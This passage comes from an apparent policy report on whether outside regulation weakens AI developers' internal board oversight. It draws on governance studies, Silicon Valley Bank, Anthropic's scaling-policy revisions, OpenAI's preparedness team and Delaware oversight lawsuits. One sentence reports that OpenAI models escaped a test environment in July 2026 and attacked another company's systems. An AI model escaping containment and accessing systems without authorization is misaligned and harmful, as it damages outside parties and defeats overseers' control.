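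*Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (Kay and Vojtech, 2015), a discussion paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, covered 3,409 companies, including many small ones. The rules required a majority of independent directors and independent committees for audit, nominations and pay. The paper classed the 582 companies that lacked at least two of these four requirements as strongly affected. The table compares their averages with those of the other companies.

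| | Strongly affected, before | Strongly affected, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside directors as a share of the board | 63% | 74% | 79% | 83% |
| Directors' seats on other boards, per company | 2.98 | 3.05 | 9.18 | 7.05 |
| Company stock owned by the chief executive | 12.7% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Long-term debt as a share of assets | 14.8% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
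| Chief executives replaced each year | 3% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

After adjusting for differences between the companies, Kay and Vojtech found that chief executives' holdings fell by 0.7 percentage points more at the strongly affected companies. They interpret this as substitution, because a company with more outside directors may have less need to tie its chief executive's wealth to its stock. Debt ended up about 1 percentage point higher than it would have been had it followed the trend at other companies, perhaps because lenders charge less when the board is more independent.

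Kay and Vojtech's result contradicts the finding by Guo and colleagues that affected companies cut their debt. The two studies define the affected companies differently, and Kay and Vojtech include more small companies, which could explain the conflict. Still, the conflict shows how fragile such results are, since both teams studied the same reform and asked the same fairly simple question.

The exchanges required changes to boards themselves, and the researchers asked whether companies then weakened other checks. A law requiring AI developers to have a safety committee would raise the same question, because a developer might cut its internal audit team to pay for the committee. Government testing of models raises a different question, which is whether an existing committee would do less. None of this evidence can show whether boards do less when a regulator oversees the company.

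Companies may not change practices that exchange rules leave voluntary. *The Value of Regulating Corporate Governance*, from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, describes research by Reena Aggarwal, Jason Schloetzer and Rohan Williamson on companies that had been badly governed before the reforms. The gap in value between these companies and comparable ones shrank by 48% after the reforms. But nearly a decade later, two practices that the rules had not mentioned persisted: the companies were still more likely to do business with their own executives or those executives' associates, and they kept pay policies that many people consider signs of poor governance.

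Part of the 48% may have little to do with the rules. Companies that start far behind often catch up somewhat, and the worst may fail or be sold, which improves the average of those that remain. The finding about voluntary practices is harder to dismiss, and it matters for AI developers because current measures leave so much to the company. The White House accord calls for an independent board committee but doesn't call for the committee to have the power to stop a release. A developer that behaved like these companies would appoint the committee on time and leave its powers as weak as before.

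### What a count of independent directors misses

Many of these studies count directors, but the results in the table show that a count can reveal little. Outside directors' share of the board rose by 11 percentage points at the strongly affected companies, yet the share of chief executives replaced each year rose by the same four points at those companies as elsewhere. Kay and Vojtech also found no reduction in excessive pay and no improvement in shareholder returns.

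A count of independent directors also doesn't show who joined a board and who left. Compared with the other companies, the strongly affected ones removed about half an inside director on average and hired slightly less than half an outside one. The insider who left might have known which of the company's reports to distrust. The number of independent directors would rise by one whether the newcomer was a retired chief executive with useful experience or someone with seats on four other boards and no time to read anything carefully.

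The loss could be larger at an AI developer, because when a chief scientist gives up a board seat to an independent director, the board may lose the only member who knows in detail how the company tests its models.

The rules may also have targeted the wrong companies. Kay and Vojtech scored companies from 0 to 6 on arrangements that protect managers from shareholders, such as takeover defenses. Companies that had to change their boards because they had too few independent directors averaged 1.6, while a matched group averaged 2.3. By this measure, the companies that had to change already gave shareholders more power than the matched group did.

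Court cases can reveal more about what directors actually did, as lawsuits over the aircraft maker Boeing and the ice cream company Blue Bell have shown. Official investigations after a company fails can do the same.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Its parent company was listed on Nasdaq, so a majority of the parent's directors had to be independent. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank and in April 2023 published a review of what went wrong, including its own mistakes.

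According to the review, the directors and managers failed to manage basic risks. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully. The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. When its models showed that changes in interest rates could reduce its earnings by more than its limits allowed, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. The directors did not get adequate information from managers and did not hold them accountable.

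The Fed's supervisors didn't fully understand how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. They rated its management satisfactory until 2022, although they had repeatedly noticed weaknesses. When they identified problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. By the time it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. According to the review, weaker rules for banks of its size and a shift toward less forceful supervision also contributed.

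The review can't establish that supervision crowded out the board's own oversight. The directors may have taken comfort from the satisfactory ratings, but nobody knows what they would have done without a supervisor, and they might have been just as passive. The warnings should also have alarmed them, and in 2022 the supervisors specifically criticized the board's oversight.

Silicon Valley Bank's directors had 31 written findings, and the problems stayed unresolved while the bank continued to do business. This suggests that outside oversight of AI developers may not work just because directors find it awkward to ignore a written finding. A developer that received a critical report from an auditor might likewise agree to every recommendation and release its next model before carrying any of them out. Deadlines, and consequences for missing them, would make this harder.

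Silicon Valley Bank's failure also shows that a board and a supervisor can miss the same danger at the same time. The bank grew too fast for its own risk management or the Fed's understanding of the bank to keep up, so the board and the Fed were less independent as checks than assumed in the worked example.

One case can't show how common any of this is. People study Silicon Valley Bank because it failed, and a bank whose directors acted on an early warning would not have had a public review. To learn whether supervision usually makes boards better or worse, researchers need to compare many companies, including those where nothing went wrong.

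### What carries over to AI developers

Such comparisons will be very hard to make in AI. Bisetti needed 208 banks to detect a 25% change in spending, while SaferAI's researchers found only twelve companies with safety frameworks to score. Suppose six developers come under a new law and six do not. If one regulated developer doubles its committee's hours and the other five change nothing, their average rises by 17%, and that could reflect one new director's preference for longer meetings.

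California's law has a cutoff like the Fed's, since its main duties start when a developer's revenue passes $500 million. Researchers could in principle compare developers just above that line with those just below it, but there might be only one or two on each side, and a fast-growing developer could cross the line within months.

The effects may also take a long time to appear. Airlines adapted slowly, and the badly governed companies in the Georgetown study kept some of their old habits for nearly a decade. California's law has applied for less than a year. If a developer's board seems unchanged by the end of 2026, that is weak evidence that it won't change later.

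Founder control makes some of the results less relevant. Guo and colleagues found that companies protected themselves from takeovers and activist shareholders, but nobody can take over Anthropic or Meta against the wishes of the people who control the votes. Bisetti's finding about chairs with a lot of stock concerned chairs who were not also the chief executive. Founders hold a lot of stock too, but Mark Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive of Meta, so the owner with the strongest incentive to monitor management would be monitoring himself.

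Tests of AI models are also much less mature than bank supervision. The Fed could compare hundreds of small banks on the same measures, such as profits and bad loans, and notice when a bank looked unusual. An evaluator who reports that a model gives "limited" help with a biological weapon has no comparable set of agreed measures. A favorable result from a government evaluator therefore gives directors less reason to relax than a favorable bank examination would. It also gives them less help in investigating further, because they may not know which follow-up test would resolve their doubts.

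The most important difference between banks and AI developers is who bears the harm when oversight fails. The bank companies that lost their supervisor paid for more internal checks because their owners stood to lose money, and the owners' equity still lost about 7% of its value relative to its book value. A developer's shareholders would bear little of the harm from a pandemic that its model helped cause, so they have much less reason to pay for checks that would prevent one. If Congress overrode a state's audit requirement, developers might not replace the lost audits with their own, even though small banks partly replaced the Fed's oversight.

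## Have AI developers weakened their own oversight since the first laws?

Anthropic dropped its best-known voluntary safety promise less than two months after California's law took effect, though the law was probably not the main reason. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added prominent people to the bodies that oversee their executives, and six developers signed an accord that calls for an independent board committee.

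The table marks each change against four things that could weaken: the board's structure, its effort, its power to stop a release, and the company's promises beyond the law. Public records can show what companies wrote and whom they appointed, but not how hard directors worked. The order of events alone can't show that a law caused any of the changes. Anthropic appears most often partly because it publishes dated versions of its policy with a log of changes. Other developers may have changed as much with fewer people noticing.

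| Date | Change | Stronger | Weaker | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows a security promise | | Promises | |
| October 2025 | OpenAI agrees terms for its safety committee with two attorneys general | Power | | |
| December 2025 | Anthropic separates its legal compliance framework from its voluntary policy | | | Promises |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the voluntary policy and drops its pledge to pause | Power, in one situation | Promises; power, because directors hear later | |
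| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Trust call for outside reviews | Power, for the Trust | | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic shows its full risk reports to fewer staff but discloses each redaction | | | Promises |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reassigns its work on catastrophic risks | | | Effort, through what directors are told |
| July and October 2026 | Two new trustees join Anthropic's Trust | | | Structure |
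| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's safety committee | Structure | | |
| September 2026 | Six developers sign the White House accord | Promises | | |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus reveals a board safety and risk committee | | | Structure |
| December 2026 | The six say they will aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January | | | Effort |

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law, arguing that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete (Anthropic, 2025). On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

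Anthropic said its new Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

The split matters because a large developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53. Breaking the scaling policy probably doesn't, since Anthropic doesn't present that document as its framework under the law. The company can therefore choose whether to make a promise in the framework, which California's attorney general can enforce, or in the scaling policy, where the main penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation.

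A separate voluntary policy has the advantage of leaving room for ambitious promises that a cautious lawyer would keep out of an enforceable document, but those promises are also the easiest to withdraw. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it said the law would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That protection covers only what a developer puts in its legal framework. Less than ten weeks after the announcement, Anthropic withdrew its voluntary policy's pledge to pause, though it did so openly.

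Some subjects also seem to have moved from the scaling policy to the compliance framework. The policy dropped cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats in February 2026, but the framework covers them. Anthropic may have seen no need to cover them twice. If so, the law replaced voluntary promises with enforceable ones, with no obvious loss. Alternatively, Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to result in a catastrophe, as Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

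### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May 2025, tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3. If Anthropic could not put those in place, or find a temporary measure that worked as well, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one. If it could not protect the model from theft, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

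Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so by 2026 the pledge mattered mainly for the next, more dangerous level. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the overall risk.

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, and this promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and it needs time to match those safeguards.

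In a close race, Anthropic will rarely have evidence of either. Both promises also apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. For a model that only helps an amateur make a known biological weapon, the company promises to keep its existing safeguards or better ones, but no longer says it will stop if they prove inadequate.

The role of Anthropic's directors changed too.

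| | May 2025 version | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The same two people |
| When the board and the Trust hear of the decision | Before the company moves forward | Promptly after the two approve a risk report |
| What the board must approve | Changes to the policy | Changes to the policy, and risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals |
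| What the board hears about possible breaches | Regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends | Quarterly updates on all reports from staff, whether or not they proved true |

The later notice weakens the board's oversight. Under the old rule, directors could not veto a release, but they would see the safeguards report beforehand and could object. The new risk reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the risks have changed, but the policy does not require anyone to send this to the directors first. They could learn about a worrying result from a weapons-related test on the same day as the public, unless an executive chose to tell them sooner.

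The new approval rule strengthens oversight. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. The Trust gains more power from this than the board does, because lowering the required safeguards under the old footnote would apparently have meant changing the policy. The board already had to approve such changes, while the Trust could only advise on them.

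The rule also has two gaps. Version 3.0 doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals plays a "major role", so executives could perhaps avoid a vote by stressing other arguments. And because a risk report covers models that are already public, the vote might come after a model's release.

Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* mostly strengthened the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the company needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers, while the board is only consulted. But the July version guarantees the complete reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Anthropic gave secrecy and its own growth as reasons. Fewer people can now notice that a report is wrong, though 200 is still a lot.

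### Was dropping the pledge a mistake?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

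Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". It could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

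Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the footnote to escape it, which would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third because they think it is better to be honest about real-world constraints than to leave promises in place that the company won't follow. Losing the pledge worries them less than it worries others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the new risk reports, which explain the company's decisions and cover some models that only its staff use.

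They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps pushed governments to act, but a report in which the company admits to high risk while defending the release will not have the same effect. They add that Anthropic gave people the impression that its pledge was binding and failed to correct it, so some now trust its other promises less.

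Their case for honesty is convincing, but Anthropic had a fourth option. It could have kept the pledge and allowed only the board and the Trust, acting together and in public, to waive it. Executives who wanted to go ahead would then have had to persuade trustees who own no shares in the company. The approval rule in version 3.0 does part of this, but only when executives rely on comparisons with rivals. Williams and Freund suggest a similar and fairly easy improvement, requiring the board's approval before any release above a certain level of capability.

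### Law, competition or promises that could not be kept

SB 53 does not seem to have crowded out the pledge, because it does not do any of the same job. The law does not require a developer to pause, and no California official can use it to order a pause, so Anthropic's directors had no reason to think that the state had taken over this task. The company also complained that there was too little regulation. It might not admit to relying on a law, but SB 53 gave it little to rely on in this case.

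Anthropic had also begun loosening the policy before SB 53 passed. The 2023 version let the company relax its own limits because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund explain that the second version, from October 2024, broadened this exception. In May 2025, just before it activated ASL-3 that month, Anthropic weakened the security standard by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with lasting access to the systems that run its models. Anthropic argued that the threats in question did not warrant that protection.

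The law may still have had a smaller effect, by making Anthropic's decision to rewrite the scaling policy easier. Once the compliance framework existed, the company could rewrite the policy without changing its legal duties. However, SB 53 would also have let it change a single combined document, as long as it published a justification.

A competitive motive fits Anthropic's own argument that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But Anthropic had serious rivals the whole time the pledge was in place, so competition alone does not explain why it acted in February 2026.

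The timing fits better with the explanation that Anthropic rewrote the policy because a promise was about to become difficult to keep. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the next threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to show that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. The threshold after that required safeguards that Anthropic had not yet defined. Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single one, set at about the level of the higher of the two.

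Competition and cost are hard to separate here. Anthropic could always have kept its promise by stopping, but it was unwilling to stop mainly because others would carry on. Competition and cost together explain the change better than the law does. Dropping the pledge weakened Anthropic's voluntary commitments, but it is therefore poor evidence that the law crowded them out.

### OpenAI's preparedness team and other developers

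Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. According to the report, senior people in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a share listing. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

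An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks, but they differ on whether a team still exists. It matters more to the board's safety committee whether anyone still puts the results together. A model that does fairly well on both the biological and the cyber tests might be more dangerous than either result suggests, for instance because it could break into a laboratory's computers and explain what it found there. Jain may well make that combined judgment, in which case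 the committee has lost little. Otherwise, the directors might receive several reassuring reports and have to notice the connection themselves.

Nothing public shows whether the committee approved the change or asked about it. There is also no sign that SB 53 caused the change, since the reported motive was the listing and the law still requires OpenAI to follow its own framework.

There is much less evidence about the other developers. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, and many used its policy as a model. Williams and Freund worry that some will treat version 3.0 of that policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like its risk reports. SaferAI's researchers scored twelve frameworks in December 2025, just before California's duties began. Scoring the same companies again on the same criteria would be a good way to check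 whether their commitments have weakened since then.

Even then, a higher score might mean little, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance in a framework, and a company could gain points by writing down what it already did. California also has some influence over how much developers write. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

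### Stronger board bodies in autumn 2026

By autumn, developers were under pressure from several sources. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's systems. Carnegie's researchers describe such unauthorized access as a once hypothetical risk that is now documented. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to. In September, the White House accord called for independent board committees.

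OpenAI's safety committee gained a member who studies how AI systems go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus named the two directors on its safety and risk committee. Anthropic's Trust gained Ben Bernanke, whom Anthropic (2026) describes as independent of its management and investors. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined the Trust after him.

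Some of this may only look like an improvement. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know when it created its committee, which could have existed for a year before it appeared in the prospectus. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose things it could previously keep private, so outsiders may partly be seeing existing oversight for the first time. The new trustees are distinguished, but they strengthen the Trust only if they are better placed to check the company than the people they replaced, or if they filled seats that would otherwise have stayed empty.

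Almost nothing is known about what the boards did in response to the incidents. No public record shows a committee demanding an investigation, setting conditions for further tests or refusing a release, although any of these may have happened in private. New appointments are fairly weak evidence by comparison, because they cost a company little, whereas blocking a launch could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

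The causes are also hard to separate, because the incidents, the listings and the accord came within a few months of each other. The accord is the most directly connected to board committees, but it is not legally binding, so it can't show how boards respond to mandatory oversight.

A better example is OpenAI's agreement a year earlier with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who made a board committee more powerful, as one would expect if external and internal oversight are complements. But they had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure, and regulators can't count on other developers needing theirs.

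Listing could strengthen or weaken a developer's oversight of itself. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, centers on who can say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning makes a costly delay somewhat easier for directors to defend, but they now also have public shareholders who will see the stock price fall.

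According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special voting share is gone, its directors will serve three-year terms, with one of three groups up for election each year. Angry investors could not replace the whole board at once, which would protect careless directors as well as careful ones.

### How a proper test would work

To test for crowding out, researchers would need to compare developers that came under a new law with similar developers that did not. The state laws start on different dates, so researchers can check whether boards change after each one. The natural comparison group is developers below California's revenue threshold, which are exempt from most of the law's duties.

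Comparing the months before and after each law took effect would be misleading, because companies prepare for laws in advance. Anthropic split its documents 13 days before SB 53 took effect, so a study that used 1 January as the dividing line would count the split as part of the company's normal behavior before the law. It would be better to start the comparison before anyone expected the law, but that date is hard to identify because California had already tried to regulate AI with an earlier bill, SB 1047.

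The researchers would then need to measure what boards do. They could measure effort by counting the safety committee's meetings and the hours its members spent on each release. They could measure power by the share of the releases it considered that the committee refused, delayed or set conditions on. A fall in that share would be ambiguous, because the committee might have become timid or managers might have learned to bring it only models that were ready.

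Counting promises that go beyond the law can also mislead, because a new law can lower the count even if the developer withdraws nothing. Suppose a developer makes 30 voluntary promises and a new law makes 12 of them compulsory. Researchers should then track the 18 that still go beyond the law. If only 15 of those are left a year later, the developer has dropped a sixth of them.

METR (2025) has done some of the groundwork by sorting the contents of a safety framework according to whether they come from the EU's code, SB 53 or neither. Some promises would still be hard to classify. For example, Anthropic promises to commission a review of whether it followed its scaling policy roughly once a year, and from 2028 Illinois will require an annual audit of whether the company complies with the state's law. If Anthropic then dropped its own review, researchers would have to work out how much of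 that review the audit had replaced.

The small number of companies may be the biggest obstacle. Suppose there are twelve developers, only one of them below the legal threshold, and after the law begins, every developer's committee cuts its hours except that one's. If the law had no effect, any of the twelve would be equally likely to be the exception, so there would still be a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that it was the one below the threshold. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, so even a result this clear would not meet their standard.

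The chance that the two developers below the threshold would take the top two places by luck is 1 in 66, or about 1.5%. If just two of the ten regulated developers did better than one of those two, the figure would rise to about 6%.

These calculations also assume that the companies act independently, but the companies influence each other. If Anthropic weakened a promise because of a law and a smaller developer copied the change, promises would weaken in both groups and the comparison would miss the law's effect.

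Most of the information needed to answer this question is private, including whether OpenAI's committee has ever halted a release. Listed companies normally report how often their boards met, which will help a little in Anthropic's case, but directors can meet often without asking difficult questions.

California could ask large developers for confidential figures on how often their safety committees met and how many releases they delayed. This would suit SB 53's purpose, which Carnegie's researchers describe as producing evidence to guide later policy. But for comparison, the state would also need the same figures from developers below the threshold and from the years before the law, when some of these committees may not have existed.

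## Who can hold a board safety committee to account?

Several parties can challenge the directors who sit on a board safety committee, but few can see what the committee did, and most can act only after something has gone wrong.

| Who | What they can see | What they can demand | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | Public filings; some board records, if they show good reason | Damages, paid to the company | They must show bad faith; founders may control the vote |
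| Anthropic's Trust | Information it requests, with exceptions | New directors in the seats it fills | It can't give the company orders |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Information shared with the company's board | New company directors; a halt to a release | Many of its directors may also sit on the company's board |
| California and Delaware attorneys general (for OpenAI) | What OpenAI tells them in meetings and notices | A court order to keep the 2025 terms | The terms give the committee powers but don't require it to use them |
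| Securities regulators | Filings; internal documents, in an investigation | Fines; bans on serving as a director | They police what companies tell investors, not whether models are safe |
| Employees | The tests themselves | An answer, at most | Fear for their jobs and shares |

### How an oversight claim works

Stockholders' main legal recourse is an oversight claim, often called a Caremark claim after a 1996 Delaware case. A stockholder sues on the company's behalf, arguing that the directors failed in bad faith to monitor it. If the suit succeeds, the directors or their insurers pay the company, not the people hurt by its product.

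The claim requires bad faith because most large Delaware companies protect their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, set out two ways to establish bad faith. Either the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for monitoring and reporting, or they had one and consciously failed to oversee it, which includes ignoring serious warnings it produced.

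At an AI developer, a stockholder could bring a no-system claim if nobody was responsible for telling the directors about tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. A stockholder could bring an ignored-warning claim if the board read about an alarming test result and knowingly did nothing. Directors who received the result, discussed it for an hour and wrongly decided the model was safe would probably win against either claim, because a bad decision made honestly is not bad faith.

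A stockholder who sues has to describe specific facts before a court will let the case go ahead, but can't question witnesses or demand emails until then. Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law offers a partial way around this by letting stockholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating credible signs of wrongdoing.

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed this right. Stockholders can now normally see only formal records, such as minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors for their decisions, annual financial statements and questionnaires on directors' independence. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. To get other specific records, such as emails, they must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.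 If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to hand over the nearest equivalent.

These limits probably weaken no-system claims less than ignored-warning claims. Minutes that never mention a danger are good evidence that nobody told the directors about it. But if an executive warned a director by email or over dinner, the minutes may not record the warning. A safety committee that only hears briefings may also be harder to investigate than one that votes on releases, because its slides might not count as materials for a decision.

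Finally, the stockholder has to explain why the board shouldn't decide whether the company sues. Courts allow the suit if at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, for instance because they face a serious risk of liability or owe their careers to the person accused.

### Blue Bell's ice cream

Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had to recall all its products in April 2015 after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Eight people fell ill and three of them died. The company closed its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and accepted an expensive rescue from an investor. A stockholder used the company's records to sue its executives and directors.

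Regulators had visited the plants for years. According to the complaint, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found condensation dripping into cartons at the Texas plant in 2009 and cited ten violations there in 2010. State inspectors found problems in Alabama as well. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

Managers received these results, but the board's minutes for 2014 don't mention listeria. They do record a favorable report from the Texas environmental regulator and a sanitation audit that "went well". The directors met on 19 February 2015, days after Texas health officials had told the company about more positive tests, and again did not discuss listeria. They first discussed it six days later, after a limited recall had begun, and left the response to management.

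The trial court dismissed the case. It reasoned that Blue Bell had manuals, audits, government inspections and regular reports to the board on operations, so the stockholder was really complaining that the monitoring had worked badly.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2019. Strine wrote that food-safety rules of this kind "are not typically directed at the board". At best, Blue Bell's compliance showed that managers were nominally following the law, not that the directors had any system for learning about food safety themselves. Safety was "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

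The court had to assume that the complaint's allegations were true, and decided only that they were enough to let the stockholder gather more evidence. It did not find that the directors had acted in bad faith. The case settled for $60 million in 2020, before trial.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157. In both cases, flight software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

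Boeing was under much closer government supervision than Blue Bell, and the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the 737 MAX as safe to fly. But stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers' reports were mostly about production schedules and sales. After the first crash, the directors allegedly treated it mainly as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe.

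In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case against the directors. She followed the reasoning in *Marchand* and did not accept certification as a substitute for the board's own monitoring. She allowed a no-system claim and an ignored-warning claim based on the first crash, but dismissed the separate claims against Boeing's officers. Like the Blue Bell ruling, this early decision settled whether the case could continue, not whether the directors were liable.

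*Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the ruling in a series of Delaware decisions that exposed independent directors to possible personal liability after product-safety disasters. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

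Boeing's safety problems continued after the settlement. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. A lawsuit can push a board to improve how it hears about safety problems, but it can't ensure that the company builds its planes properly.

### Does the reasoning fit AI models?

Much of the new oversight of AI resembles Blue Bell's inspections. For example, the incident reports that California requires may never reach the directors. A board that cited those reports to defend itself against an oversight claim would be making the argument that failed in both cases. If their lawyers explain this, directors should be less willing to cut back their own work when a regulator arrives.

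The idea of a mission-critical risk also fits some developers well. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI models and products built on them, so a dangerous model threatens their whole business, as listeria threatened Blue Bell's. At Alphabet or Meta, directors could more plausibly argue that AI is one major risk among several.

New safety laws can make an oversight claim easier to bring. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a second weapons test, and executives tell the board that they plan to skip it because releasing this week would bring in an extra $200 million. In California, the company could be fined up to $1 million for breaking the framework. Directors may not treat that fine as a price, as the parents in Haifa could when they were late, because Delaware law treats knowingly breaking the law for profit as disloyal. Stockholders could sue the directors for the company's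 losses from the decision, which might be far more than the fine.

A claim against directors for poor oversight is weaker when the company had no clear legal duty to meet. The software company SolarWinds disclosed in December 2020 that a cyberattack had given Russian hackers access to its customers. The board committee responsible for cyber risk had allegedly not reported on it to the full board for more than two years. A Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors in 2022. He considered the oversight poor but found no bad faith, and the complaint did not show that the directors had let the company break the law.

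Outside findings that reach the board also count as warnings. If an auditor tells the directors that staff are skipping tests and they do nothing for a year, the report could become the main evidence in a claim that they ignored a warning. Managers might respond by asking auditors to put less in writing. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm, concluded from Boeing that directors should document their safety work in records the company can show to stockholders. This encourages boards to do the work, but also to write minutes with a future judge in mind.

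Directors can easily meet this standard. Strine explained that plaintiffs usually lose when the company has a relevant committee, regular reports to the board or outside auditors, and that courts don't judge how well the system worked. OpenAI's safety committee would probably defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system, and so would almost any committee that meets regularly to discuss model tests. The independent board committee in the White House accord could therefore give directors a good legal defense even if it never delayed a release.

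Most oversight claims fail for this reason. Strine quotes an earlier description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". In cases he cites, judges dismissed claims against the directors of a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, of Citigroup after it lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and of General Motors after faulty cars killed customers. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, says the Blue Bell ruling "does not signal a sea change".

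The fear of a lawsuit may still improve boards, since directors don't want to spend years in litigation. But it mostly gives them a reason to set up a committee, schedule its meetings and answer written warnings, and much less reason to ask whether the weapons test was hard enough.

An oversight claim also requires a loss to the company. If a developer releases a reckless model and no harm follows, its stock price may rise, and stockholders have nothing to recover. If the model helps cause a pandemic, the company may be bankrupt long before a court rules, and insurance of a few hundred million dollars would cover only a tiny fraction of the harm.

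### Public benefit corporations and their founders

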